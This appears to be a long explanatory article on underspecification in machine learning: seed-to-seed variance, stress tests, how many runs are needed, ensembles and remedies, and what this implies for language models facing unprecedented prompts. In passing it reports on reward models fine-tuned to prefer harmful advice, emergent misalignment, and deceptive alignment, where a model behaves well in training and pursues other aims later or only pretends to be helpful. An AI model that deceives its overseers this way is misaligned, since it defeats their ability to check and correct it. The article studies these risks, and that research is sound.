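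Some errors were the same across seeds. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for helpfulness with the average score of five reward models, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. All five reward models gave lists high scores, so models trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong.

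Later work has confirmed that separately trained reward models give different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers trained separately on the same data and attached to one shared network. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, and adding a different constant to each layer's scores could not explain that range. The layers might still differ partly in scale, since one that doubled every score would add to the variance but rank the answers in the same order.

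Emergent misalignment also occurs in reward models. Puri and Prakash took two strong open reward models with about 8 billion weights and fine-tuned them on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, labelling the harmful answer as the better one. Before fine-tuning, neither model ever scored the harmful answer higher on held-out pairs of advice. Afterwards, the Llama-based model scored it higher in 86% of pairs from seven other subjects if it had been trained on medical answers, and in 97% if it had been trained on financial ones. A control trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers scored the harmful answer higher in about 10%.

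The effect was again uneven. On pairs written for the eight open questions of Betley and colleagues, the financially trained model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of cases for one question and in 3% for two others. It lost only 4.8 points overall on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and still outscored the unaltered Qwen-based model, so someone choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the one that preferred harmful advice. Its safety score fell more, by 6.6 points, but remained at 89.8%.

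## How can a developer measure underspecification and reduce it?

To find out whether a pipeline is underspecified, a developer has to train several models and compare them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* did this for images, text and medical records, and later studies have used better statistical methods.

### Repeating the training

The procedure has six steps.

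1. Change an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed, and repeat the training several times.
2. Confirm that the models' held-out scores are equal within a margin chosen in advance.
3. Run the same stress tests on every model.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread that chance alone would produce.
5. Check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score.
6. Check whether the differences are systematic, meaning that they reappear on new test items or follow a known cause, such as the pretraining seed.

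The margin in the second step should be at least as wide as the noise in the held-out test. With 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs and 84% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 9,815), or about 0.4 percentage points. A margin of 0.1 points would exclude some runs that scored lower only by chance.

For the fourth step, take the subject-object swaps in HANS, which has 1,000 pairs of each type. BERT's average accuracy on the swaps was 19%. If every run had the same ability and its answers were independent of one another, the standard deviation between runs would be at most

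√(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs had a standard deviation of 17 points. Variances add, so chance of this kind, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, could explain only about (1.2/17)², or 0.5%, of the variance. The differences between runs are therefore real, although their standard deviation may differ on sentences from other templates.

The fifth step needs more runs than developers usually have. If the held-out score and the stress-test score are unrelated, the correlation across ten runs will fall between about −0.63 and 0.63 in 95% of experiments. With 100 runs, the range narrows to about ±0.2. A developer with ten runs therefore can't tell a useless predictor from a fairly good one.

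### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a share p of runs has a defect, and the stress test always detects it. The chance that n independent runs include at least one defective model is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 5%, the developer needs 59 runs.

| Share of runs with the defect | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs |
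|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 14 | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 59 | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% | 10% |

If n runs show no defect, the defect rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. Many of the studies of large language models used two or three seeds, so even finding no defect would have ruled out only very common defects.

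Estimating an ordinary spread takes fewer runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from n runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35% for five runs and 7% for a hundred. This formula doesn't hold when runs fall into two separate groups, as they did in the question-formation experiments, so a developer should look at every run's score as well as the average and standard deviation.

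In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of models affects the stability of one such estimate. They trained pools of 100 small networks and measured the share of each pool whose accuracy was close to that of its best network. They then repeatedly resampled smaller groups from the pools. The estimated share typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points with ten models and about 3 with 100. They caution that 100 models may not be enough for other datasets or measures.

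### Lucky test scores and better models

Two models can get different scores on a test set because one is more accurate, or because the test happened to include more of the examples that it gets right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives a formula that separates the two. It uses the same split of the variance as the analysis of HANS by Zhou and colleagues, where C_i is 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise. For a test of n items, the estimated variance of the models' accuracy on the underlying distribution is

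σ² = n/(n − 1) × [ Var(test accuracy) − (1/n²) Σ_i Var(C_i) ].

All the variances are across runs. Subtracting the second term in the brackets removes the variance that independent errors would produce and leaves the variance that would remain in a longer test.

Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, changing only the seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points. By the formula, real differences in accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.034 points, so about 92% of the variance came from chance in which images were in the test set. The real differences were larger on images from other distributions.

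| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new test set of the same kind | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

The variance on drawings was about 57 times that on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern with fifty runs, and the formula rules out smaller or noisier test sets as the only cause. The absolute effect is modest, however. According to Jordan, a group of 50 runs will on average contain a pair whose accuracy on drawings differs by more than one point.

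The 1,000 runs also show that a seed that does well on one shift rarely does well on another. The R² between accuracies on two test sets was below 0.01 for every pair except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it was 0.14, probably because both sets contain many sketch-like images. A developer therefore needs a separate stress test for each kind of input that matters.

The formula requires a record of every run's answer to every item, and with few runs the estimate can be noisy enough to come out negative. A simpler check is to split the test set in half and see whether the runs that do best on one half also do best on the other. Jordan did this with 60,000 runs of a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

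### Which random choices matter most?

Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of the data and the dropout pattern one at a time and then all together. They trained two-layer networks on three tables of numerical data, and a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights on two sets of small images.

On tabular data, the starting weights affected results more than the dropout pattern or the data order. On a dataset of recorded letter names, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points when only the starting weights varied, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 points when only the dropout pattern or only the data order varied. Models with different starting weights also differed more in their predictions for individual cases and in the features they relied on. On images, the three sources had similar effects. Apicella and colleagues used a different architecture for each kind of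 data, so they can't say whether the data or the architecture caused the difference between tables and images.

Their experiment also shows why counting near-optimal models is a poor measure of underspecification. Changing the starting weights often left fewer models within the margin of the best one than changing the data order or dropout did, but those models' predictions differed more from one another.

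In Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, any one source of randomness could produce about as much variation as all the sources combined. After 64 passes through the data, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when the starting weights, data order and random image alterations all varied. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 produced a network that disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images after 128 passes, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. In shorter runs, each source contributed only part of the variation.

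Training is so sensitive to small changes that fixing one random choice may not make the results any more stable. Fixing all of them makes a run repeatable, which helps with debugging, but the seed is still arbitrary. A developer who wants to know what a pipeline can produce should vary all the random choices together, and vary them one at a time only to find the cause of a difference between runs.

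### Retraining gives a lower bound

Once sampling noise is removed, the spread between runs is a lower bound on how much near-optimal models can differ, because retraining finds only solutions that the training procedure used can reach, and a finite number of runs finds only some of those.

In an extreme example, Teney and colleagues froze a network that had been trained on the Camelyon17 tissue images and trained only a new output layer with different seeds. Accuracy at the unseen hospital was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across seeds. The six-step procedure would therefore find almost no underspecification in this pipeline. But when the researchers forced several output layers to differ from one another, accuracy at the unseen hospital varied widely, above and below 68.4%. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals did not predict which models would do well at the unseen one.

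Retraining and deliberately searching for different solutions are both valid, but they measure different things. Retraining estimates how much models will vary if the developer runs the same pipeline again. The search shows how much solutions that fit the data equally well can differ, and so what might happen if someone changed the architecture or the optimiser. Like retraining, the search gives only a lower bound on that difference, because it can miss solutions.

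### Adding examples that separate the rules

The most direct remedy is to add training examples on which the rival rules give different answers. A model that uses the wrong rule then has a higher loss, so the set of near-optimal models shrinks. When Ahuja and colleagues added question-formation examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the part of the network that followed the linear rule disappeared.

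In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), Min, McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus new pairs generated from existing MNLI sentences, for example by swapping subjects and objects. The best version raised BERT's accuracy on test pairs that depend on word order from 28% to 73% without affecting its MNLI accuracy. The improvement extended to constructions that they had not used in the new examples.

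This remedy requires the developer to know the rival rules, at least roughly. The examples must also be varied. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, models that saw fewer than five sentence structures applied the right rule only to those structures.

Developers can also alter training examples without having a particular rival rule in mind, for instance by flipping or cropping images. Jordan compared two ways of weakening a CIFAR-10 pipeline. Removing the image alterations and removing 80% of the training data each reduced average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without the alterations as with less data. Jordan doesn't know why the alterations stabilise training. Each alteration may rule out some solutions, such as those that depend on an object's exact position, but the experiment doesn't test this.

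### Choosing a model by stress test

If runs differ, a developer can train many models and keep the one that does best on the stress test. This works only if the differences between models persist on new items. Jordan found that this can vary a lot when he fine-tuned each of the two main versions of BERT 1,000 times to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Share of the variance that is real |
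|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million weights | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT, 340 million weights | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

The last column is calculated by squaring and dividing the other two. It is roughly the share of a model's lead on one test that we would expect it to keep on a second test of the same length. Picking the best seed is nearly useless for the smaller model, since the 15% of runs that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger model, a good score mostly reflected a real difference between runs. Much of the larger model's variation came from unstable training, which Mosbach and colleagues (2020) suggest reducing by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and then training for longer at a lower rate.

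Choosing among many models also inflates the winner's score on the test used to choose it. If 50 models are equally good and the noise in the test has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the top scorer will be about 2.7 points above the average by luck. A developer should therefore choose the model on one part of the stress test and report its score on another. If the test is built from templates, the two parts should use different templates.

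A developer can also choose a model by the wrong stress test. In Teney and colleagues' tests on Camelyon17, the models that did best at one unfamiliar hospital usually did not do best at another. Choosing by accuracy on a few labelled examples from the place where the model will be used may be better. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the final test hospital, fewer than 1,000, and the models' accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the hospital's images. But that hospital supplied only ten slides, so if the sample came from the same slides as the rest, a near-perfect match is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how the models would do on the hospital's next patients.

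### Averaging several models

Another option is to keep all the models and average their predictions, which is called an ensemble. If each model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average of K models has variance

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

Adding models reduces the part of the error that is specific to each run, but the part the runs share, ρv, stays the same however large K becomes.

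An ensemble can be much more accurate than its members when their errors are mostly unrelated. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks trained without image alterations averaged 87.5% accuracy, and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. But Teney and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles failed completely on the images made of four tiles. Every network had learned to use the digit tile, so averaging them only made the same shortcut more stable. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem, since they all gave lists high scores.

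Voting can also make things worse. Suppose each of 25 runs learns the right rule with probability 30% and the wrong one otherwise, and the runs vote on inputs where the rules disagree. The right rule wins only if at least 13 runs have learned it, which happens about 1.7% of the time, whereas a single run has a 30% chance of being right. If that probability is 70%, voting raises the chance of a correct answer to about 98%. An ensemble mostly gives the answer that the pipeline favours, so a developer who relies on one needs to know that this answer is correct.

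When good models in an ensemble disagree about a case, Apicella and colleagues recommend treating it as uncertain rather than giving the user a single unqualified prediction. A clinic could send such cases to a doctor. Checking for disagreement doesn't catch errors that all the models share.

### Training models to differ

Teney and colleagues train a group of models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. For each input, they calculate how each model's output would change if the input changed slightly. This gives a list of numbers called the input gradient. For two models with input gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them,

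(g₁·g₂)² / [(g₁·g₁)(g₂·g₂)].

It is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they point along the same line.

The penalty alone produced models that differed from one another but were useless, because each relied on a few scattered pixels. A second penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. The method needs unlabelled images to learn which changes are natural, ideally images of the kind the model will be used on.

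For the four-tile images, the table gives the accuracy of the best model for each tile, averaged over the four tiles. Chance is 50%.

| Training method | Average of the best accuracies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
| Eight models, first penalty only | 63.0% |
| Eight models, both penalties | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, further training and combination of models | 85.4% |
| Training directly on the test distribution | 85.5% |

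On Camelyon17, one output layer in a group of about a dozen reached 82.5% accuracy at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. NoisyStudent, another method in the same comparison, did better, averaging 86.7%.

These figures all assume that the developer picks the best model every time, but the developer can't identify that model from the training data. Some of the models the method produces are worse than the ordinary one, so choosing at random could do harm. For the four-tile images, the researchers learned the natural variation from the unlabelled test images, which a developer may not be able to do. Ordinary training chooses among the models arbitrarily, without the developer noticing. The method reveals that choice, but the developer still needs information beyond the training data to make it.

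### Building in domain knowledge

Experts sometimes know before seeing any data that certain kinds of behaviour are wrong. A developer can build this knowledge into training to rule out models that behave in those ways. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to records of 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer in the United States. The models predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, rather than a neural network.

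Five clinicians completed a survey about how each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. After discussing the answers with a clinician, the researchers identified nine features for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival, including age, cancer stage and the level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood. The unconstrained model broke this rule for several of them, even though it was trained on data from more than 68,000 patients. For example, its predicted survival sometimes rose with cancer stage. The constrained model followed the rule, and both models had an AUC of 0.77.

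The researchers also trained both kinds of model on smaller samples, drawing 300 different samples of each size. The constraints improved AUC with 100 or 200 patients, but from 300 patients upwards the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. Their predictions for individual patients became more alike with more data, but the difference levelled off above zero. The data were therefore not enough to choose between the two patterns, much as early infection counts were not enough to choose between the epidemic curves, so the choice depended on the clinicians' knowledge.

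The study is limited evidence that constraints reduce underspecification. Vallon and colleagues compared each constrained model with its unconstrained partner, which doesn't show whether constrained models agree more with one another. Their test patients came from the same database as the training patients, so the equal AUC doesn't show that the models would perform equally well at other hospitals. Constraints also don't restrict how a model uses the other features, and a mistaken rule would cause the same error in every constrained model. The method suits tables of named measurements, because nobody can write a similar rule for a single pixel or for a word in a prompt.

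### Making near-optimal models agree

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, start from the fact that two models can't both be right if they give the same group of people different probabilities. In their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, the computer looks for the two models that disagree most and for the group of validation cases on which one predicts much higher probabilities than the other. It then checks which model's predictions are further from the actual outcomes in that group and shifts that model's predictions by

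z = λ(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)(m̄ − f̄).

Here f̄ is the model's average prediction for the group, ȳ is the share of the group with a positive outcome, m̄ is the average prediction of all the models, and λ sets how much weight the real outcomes get.

Suppose a model gives a group an average probability of 0.70, but only 45% of the group had the outcome. All the models together predicted 0.50. With λ = 0.5, the shift is −0.225, and the model's new average is 0.475. The algorithm keeps a shift only if it makes the model more accurate on that group, then applies the same shift to test cases on which the two models disagree in the same way. It repeats this until no useful correction is left.

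The researchers tested the method on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, moving house and travel time. For each, they took the 25 best models from a pool that included logistic regression, decision-tree methods and small neural networks. They measured the disagreement rate, the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Pairwise reconciliation reduced this rate by 90.5% to 99.8%, on average over ten random seeds. Accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than that of a simple average of the models.

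The method needs labelled examples of the cases on which the models disagree, to show which model is wrong. It therefore works for common cases but can do little for rare inputs or inputs from a new distribution. Haghighat and colleagues tested it only on random splits of each dataset. They also point out that it can't correct an error that all the models share, since the models don't disagree there. A developer who reports only the reduced disagreement could give users too much confidence, because the original disagreement helped show which predictions were uncertain.

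### Steering the fine-tuning of language models

Most of these remedies come from work on models that choose among a few labels. A language model can behave in many more ways, and a developer who fine-tunes one often can't afford dozens of runs. Several methods from 2025 try to make a model learn a narrow lesson from a given set of examples rather than a broad one.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes an unwanted concept from the model's internal activity while it trains. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They first use interpretability tools to find directions in the network's activity that correspond to unwanted concepts. If v is such a direction, with length 1, and h is the activity at some point in the network, they replace h during fine-tuning with

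h − (h·v)v.

The model then can't use the concept to lower its loss, so training is less likely to strengthen it. The method doesn't require changing the training data or having examples of the inputs the model will receive later. On emergent misalignment, it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at their training task. It depends on finding the right directions, so the model can still use a concept that the tools miss or that the researchers don't recognise as harmful.

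Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) train the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then test it without that instruction. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

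Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works because it makes the behaviour unsurprising. If the model gives a harmful answer a probability of 1%, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, and training changes the weights a lot. If an instruction to be harmful raises that probability to 90%, the loss is only about 0.1 nats, and training changes the weights little. The developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name, and the model may still show that behaviour if a later prompt resembles the instruction.

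A third option is the KL penalty mentioned in connection with emergent misalignment. It protects the model best on prompts similar to those the developer applies it to, and how well it protects the model on other prompts depends on the same inductive bias that caused the problem.

The average effect of each of the three methods is not enough to judge whether it reduces underspecification. If the average share of misaligned answers falls tenfold, every run may give a tenth as many, or one run in ten may give as many as before while the rest give none. A developer who will release only one model needs to know which happened. If 10% of runs have a defect, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

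## What do these results say about one language model facing an unprecedented prompt?

A developer usually releases one language model, and users will eventually send it a prompt unlike any document in its training text. A low average loss on held-out text does little to predict the response, because such prompts contribute almost nothing to that average. The developer can learn a good deal about the released model by testing it, but much less about another model trained with the same pipeline.

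### The checkpoint and the pipeline

A checkpoint is a fixed function. Anyone who can run it can enter a prompt c and calculate the probability of any continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₖ | c) = q(y₁|c) × q(y₂|c, y₁) × … × q(yₖ|c, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

If this model refuses a request, it makes no difference to its users that a model trained with another seed would have complied. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to probabilities they compute, so a tester has to repeat the prompt. If 300 answers include no harmful one, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers to that prompt are harmful.

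One training run is weak evidence about the pipeline. If the resulting model has no defect, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the defect appears in at most 95% of runs. This matters when the developer retrains the model, or when another company copies a published method and expects the same behavior.

Some prompts can't be tried in advance, perhaps because they describe events that have not happened. Others can be run, but the developer can't tell whether the answer is right. In both cases the developer has to infer the model's behaviour from prompts that are easier to test, although BERT's results on one stress test did little to predict its results on most others.

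*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* explains that data from an unchanged environment can't establish how an agent will behave after someone intervenes to change it, although they can sometimes set bounds. Suppose that 99% of the prompts a model receives resemble tested ones, and that it behaves as intended on 99.9% of those. Its overall rate of intended behaviour then lies between 98.9% and 99.9%, but its rate on the remaining 1% of prompts could be anything from 0% to 100%. Narrowing that second range requires an assumption about how the model generalises to those prompts.

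### Is the model's behaviour one draw from many?

One pessimistic argument has three premises: many models would have reached about the same loss, the training pipeline could have returned several of them, and those models respond to the new prompt in importantly different ways. If all three hold, the released model's response to that prompt is largely a matter of chance, and its low loss is no reason to expect a good one.

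Suppose the candidates fall into types, with a share πₖ of runs producing type k, and type k behaving as intended on the prompt with probability bₖ. The chance that a new run behaves as intended is

p = Σₖ πₖ bₖ.

This formula does not include the number of candidates. A million badly behaved candidates make almost no difference if training almost never reaches them. If every run reaches the same badly behaved candidate, p is near zero and the result does not vary between runs.

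The first premise, that the candidates exist, is the safest. Hudson and Treutlein's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a system that learns to predict from historical records, none of which includes an outcome that its own predictions affected. The system could learn to predict what will happen once people have read its prediction, or what would happen without the prediction. Both policies fit the records equally well.

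The two policies give different forecasts when people trust the system. Suppose a share price will rise to 110 if the system forecasts a rise, fall to 90 if it forecasts a fall, and reach 102 if nobody sees a forecast. A system that allows for its own influence can forecast either 110 or 90 and be right. A system that ignores its influence forecasts 102 and will probably be wrong, but it has no incentive to steer the market. One proposed remedy hides a small share of predictions until the outcome is known and trains only on those. Hudson and Treutlein point out that operators who want an answer will rephrase the question and ask again, so the hidden prediction can still influence the outcome.

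Many differences between candidates are harmless, such as a preference for one synonym over another, so the third premise has to be checked case by case. Differences on inputs that are rare in the training text can still be harmful, though. For example, a software tool released after the text was collected won't appear in it, but could soon account for a large part of a model's work.

### Does training reach more than one candidate?

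The debate about path dependence concerns the second premise. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If it is high, a small change in procedure can change how the final model treats unfamiliar inputs, so different companies would have to copy a safe procedure very exactly. But a check halfway through training would be more informative, because traits that appear early tend to last. If path dependence is low, similar procedures give similar models, but a late reorganisation of the network can invalidate an early check.

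Hubinger (2022) discusses evidence for high and low path dependence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on whether a model might behave well in training only to pursue other aims later. For high path dependence, he cites the hundred BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, and reinforcement learning, in which the same set-up sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For low path dependence, he cites grokking on arithmetic, where a network eventually finds the exact algorithm whatever it learned earlier. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with choosing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible, with a continuum between them.

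The arithmetic example is weak evidence about unprecedented prompts. Underspecification concerns solutions that perform equally well on held-out data. A network that has memorised its training sums fails on new ones, so it can be distinguished from a network that has learned the algorithm using ordinary held-out data.

The result on random weights doesn't imply that runs agree either. Suppose that, among all the weight settings that fit the data, 70% follow one rule and 30% follow another. If gradient descent behaves like a random choice among these settings, about 70% of seeds will produce the first rule and the rest the second. The details of the optimiser would hardly matter, yet two runs could still treat a new sentence differently. Hebbar and Hubinger list variation between runs separately from sensitivity to the training set-up, and caution that one may occur without the other.

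They remained mostly agnostic about which picture is right. One reader replied that the answer probably differs between training processes, and that low path dependence is hard to prove because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on nearly all inputs. Another would have bet on almost no path dependence, because machine learning results replicate well. Later experiments support the first reader. In question formation, every seed learned the linear rule from some data mixtures, but seeds split between the rules on others. Replicated benchmark scores don't establish low path dependence, since the Pythia seeds had similar scores but disagreed on many individual answers.

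Hubinger uses a simple image task to show how strong a shared bias can be. A network learns to tell blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and then sees the same shapes with the colours swapped. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape fit the training data equally well, but according to Hubinger, training always produces a network that classifies by colour.

A shared bias can also favour simplicity over accuracy. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) recalls a theory of Bayesian learning in which a simpler, less accurate model can win against a more accurate but complex one. In the theory's leading approximation, learning from n tokens favours the solution with the lowest value of

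nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss per token and λ measures complexity. Take a solution that handles a rare set of contexts correctly and so saves 10 nats on each. If those contexts make up one in 100 million, the saving over a trillion tokens is 100,000 nats. Since ln n is about 27.6, the solution wins even if its λ is higher by as much as 3,600. If the contexts make up one in 10¹⁴, the saving is 0.1 nats, which justifies almost no extra complexity.

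The theory predicts that a model will extend the rules it learned elsewhere to prompts that rare, whether or not the developer wants that. *You Are What You Eat* argues that this is dangerous when developers try to teach a system complex human values, because many training datasets may also be consistent with simplistic and dangerous alternatives. Neural network training only approximates Bayesian learning, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

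### Do larger models become alike?

Larger Pythia models agreed more across seeds, which suggests that variation between runs might fade with size. The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. If so, two large predictors might also generalise to a new prompt in the same way.

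The evidence consists of similarity scores between models' internal representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher scores merely because they are larger. The paper corrects for this with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the inputs so that the two models' representations no longer correspond, recalculates the score each time, and checks how far the real score exceeds these chance scores. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are one another's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

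Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of that conclusion. They show that the disappearance can result from applying the correction to the highest score over many pairs of layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that models could share a statistical model of their data without converging on a single underlying reality, and that part of their agreement could come from spurious correlations.

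Two models could agree on which familiar prompts a new one most resembles but disagree on how close it is to them. This disagreement may matter for unprecedented prompts, because in Li, Dai and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment, a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data predicted how harmful the answer would be. The two models could therefore apply a learned habit to different extents. Nobody has tested this on separately pretrained models.

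Comparing models' answers is more direct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to count how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
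| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. According to the regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

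These figures probably overstate the bias that models share. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on an "error" that is correct. Even so, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that similarity rose with capability across popular models, using a score that adjusts for accuracy. The score has the same form as Cohen's κ, which van der Wal and colleagues applied to the Pythia seeds, but it calculates observed agreement from the probabilities that the models give to each option, and chance agreement from how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 80%, the score is about 0.42.

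Evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events and reported that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and two models' errors on a question both subtract the same outcome, which creates a correlation by itself. If outcomes have a variance of 0.23 and forecasts a variance of 0.06, two forecasters whose forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes will have errors that correlate at

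0.23 / (0.23 + 0.06) ≈ 0.79.

The real models were better than that, so the example doesn't explain their result exactly. But it shows that a high correlation is not enough to conclude that the models share a bias.

The leaderboard studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, and their exam questions are on subjects that the training text covers well. Companies train on much of the same public text, which could explain why their models make the same mistakes. Shared text contributes least to agreement when a prompt is unlike any training document, and the Pythia seeds agreed least on rare words.

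Agreement is also useful only if the shared answer is right. Developers who can't judge an answer often ask another language model to grade it. Goel and colleagues found that such judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Convergence would therefore make a new run more predictable but a second model less useful as an independent check.

### Describing a hypothetical situation to a predictor

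Some proposals for using language models depend heavily on how the models treat unusual prompts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that only predicts text. A user describes a situation in which a useful document would exist, and the model predicts the document. The paper compares the training data to a camera's output, because the world produces text and a data collection procedure records some of it. A prompt then works as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world it is predicting.

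In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote a report that claimed to present a solution. They note that this doesn't show whether the report was the model's best attempt.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if we know only that a model learned to predict text, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", because its behaviour outside the training distribution could be arbitrary. Their proposal must therefore also assume that the model really works as a predictor of the world. They think this is plausible, partly because prediction is a simpler goal than satisfying human preferences.

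Even a true predictor has to generalise in some way about where its text comes from. One model might predict what certain websites would show over certain years. Another might consider every process that could have produced its input, including a computer simulation. Both would predict ordinary text well, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that only tools for examining a network's internals could show which kind training had produced. Fine-tuning adds a similar ambiguity, because rewarding helpful answers could lead a model to predict either a helpful AI or one that is pretending to be helpful.

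A developer can't easily check a prediction about a situation that never occurs, because there is no real document to compare it with. Hubinger and colleagues suggest checking whether the predicted events fit what people know about the world, but they warn against relying on such checks to catch a deliberately deceptive model.

### An illustration: a document from after the training text ends

In an invented example, two predictors have learned from text that ends in December 2025. The text includes an annual bulletin on the share of homes with a certain heating system, which rose by four points a year from 20% in 2021 to 36% in 2025. A user gives both predictors the heading of the 2030 bulletin and asks for the figure. The past-style predictor repeats the 2025 figure of 36%. The trend predictor continues the four-point annual rise and writes 56%.

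The difference comes from how they interpret the date. Let r be the probability that a predictor gives to a document being genuine and dated after 2025, and m the probability it gives to a document carrying such a date but having been written earlier, as fiction or by mistake. When it sees a later date, the probability that it treats the document as genuine is

r / (r + m).

Let m be 0.0001 for both predictors. If r is 0.000001 for the past-style predictor, it gives a 1% chance that the bulletin is genuine. If r is 0.01 for the trend predictor, it gives a 99% chance.

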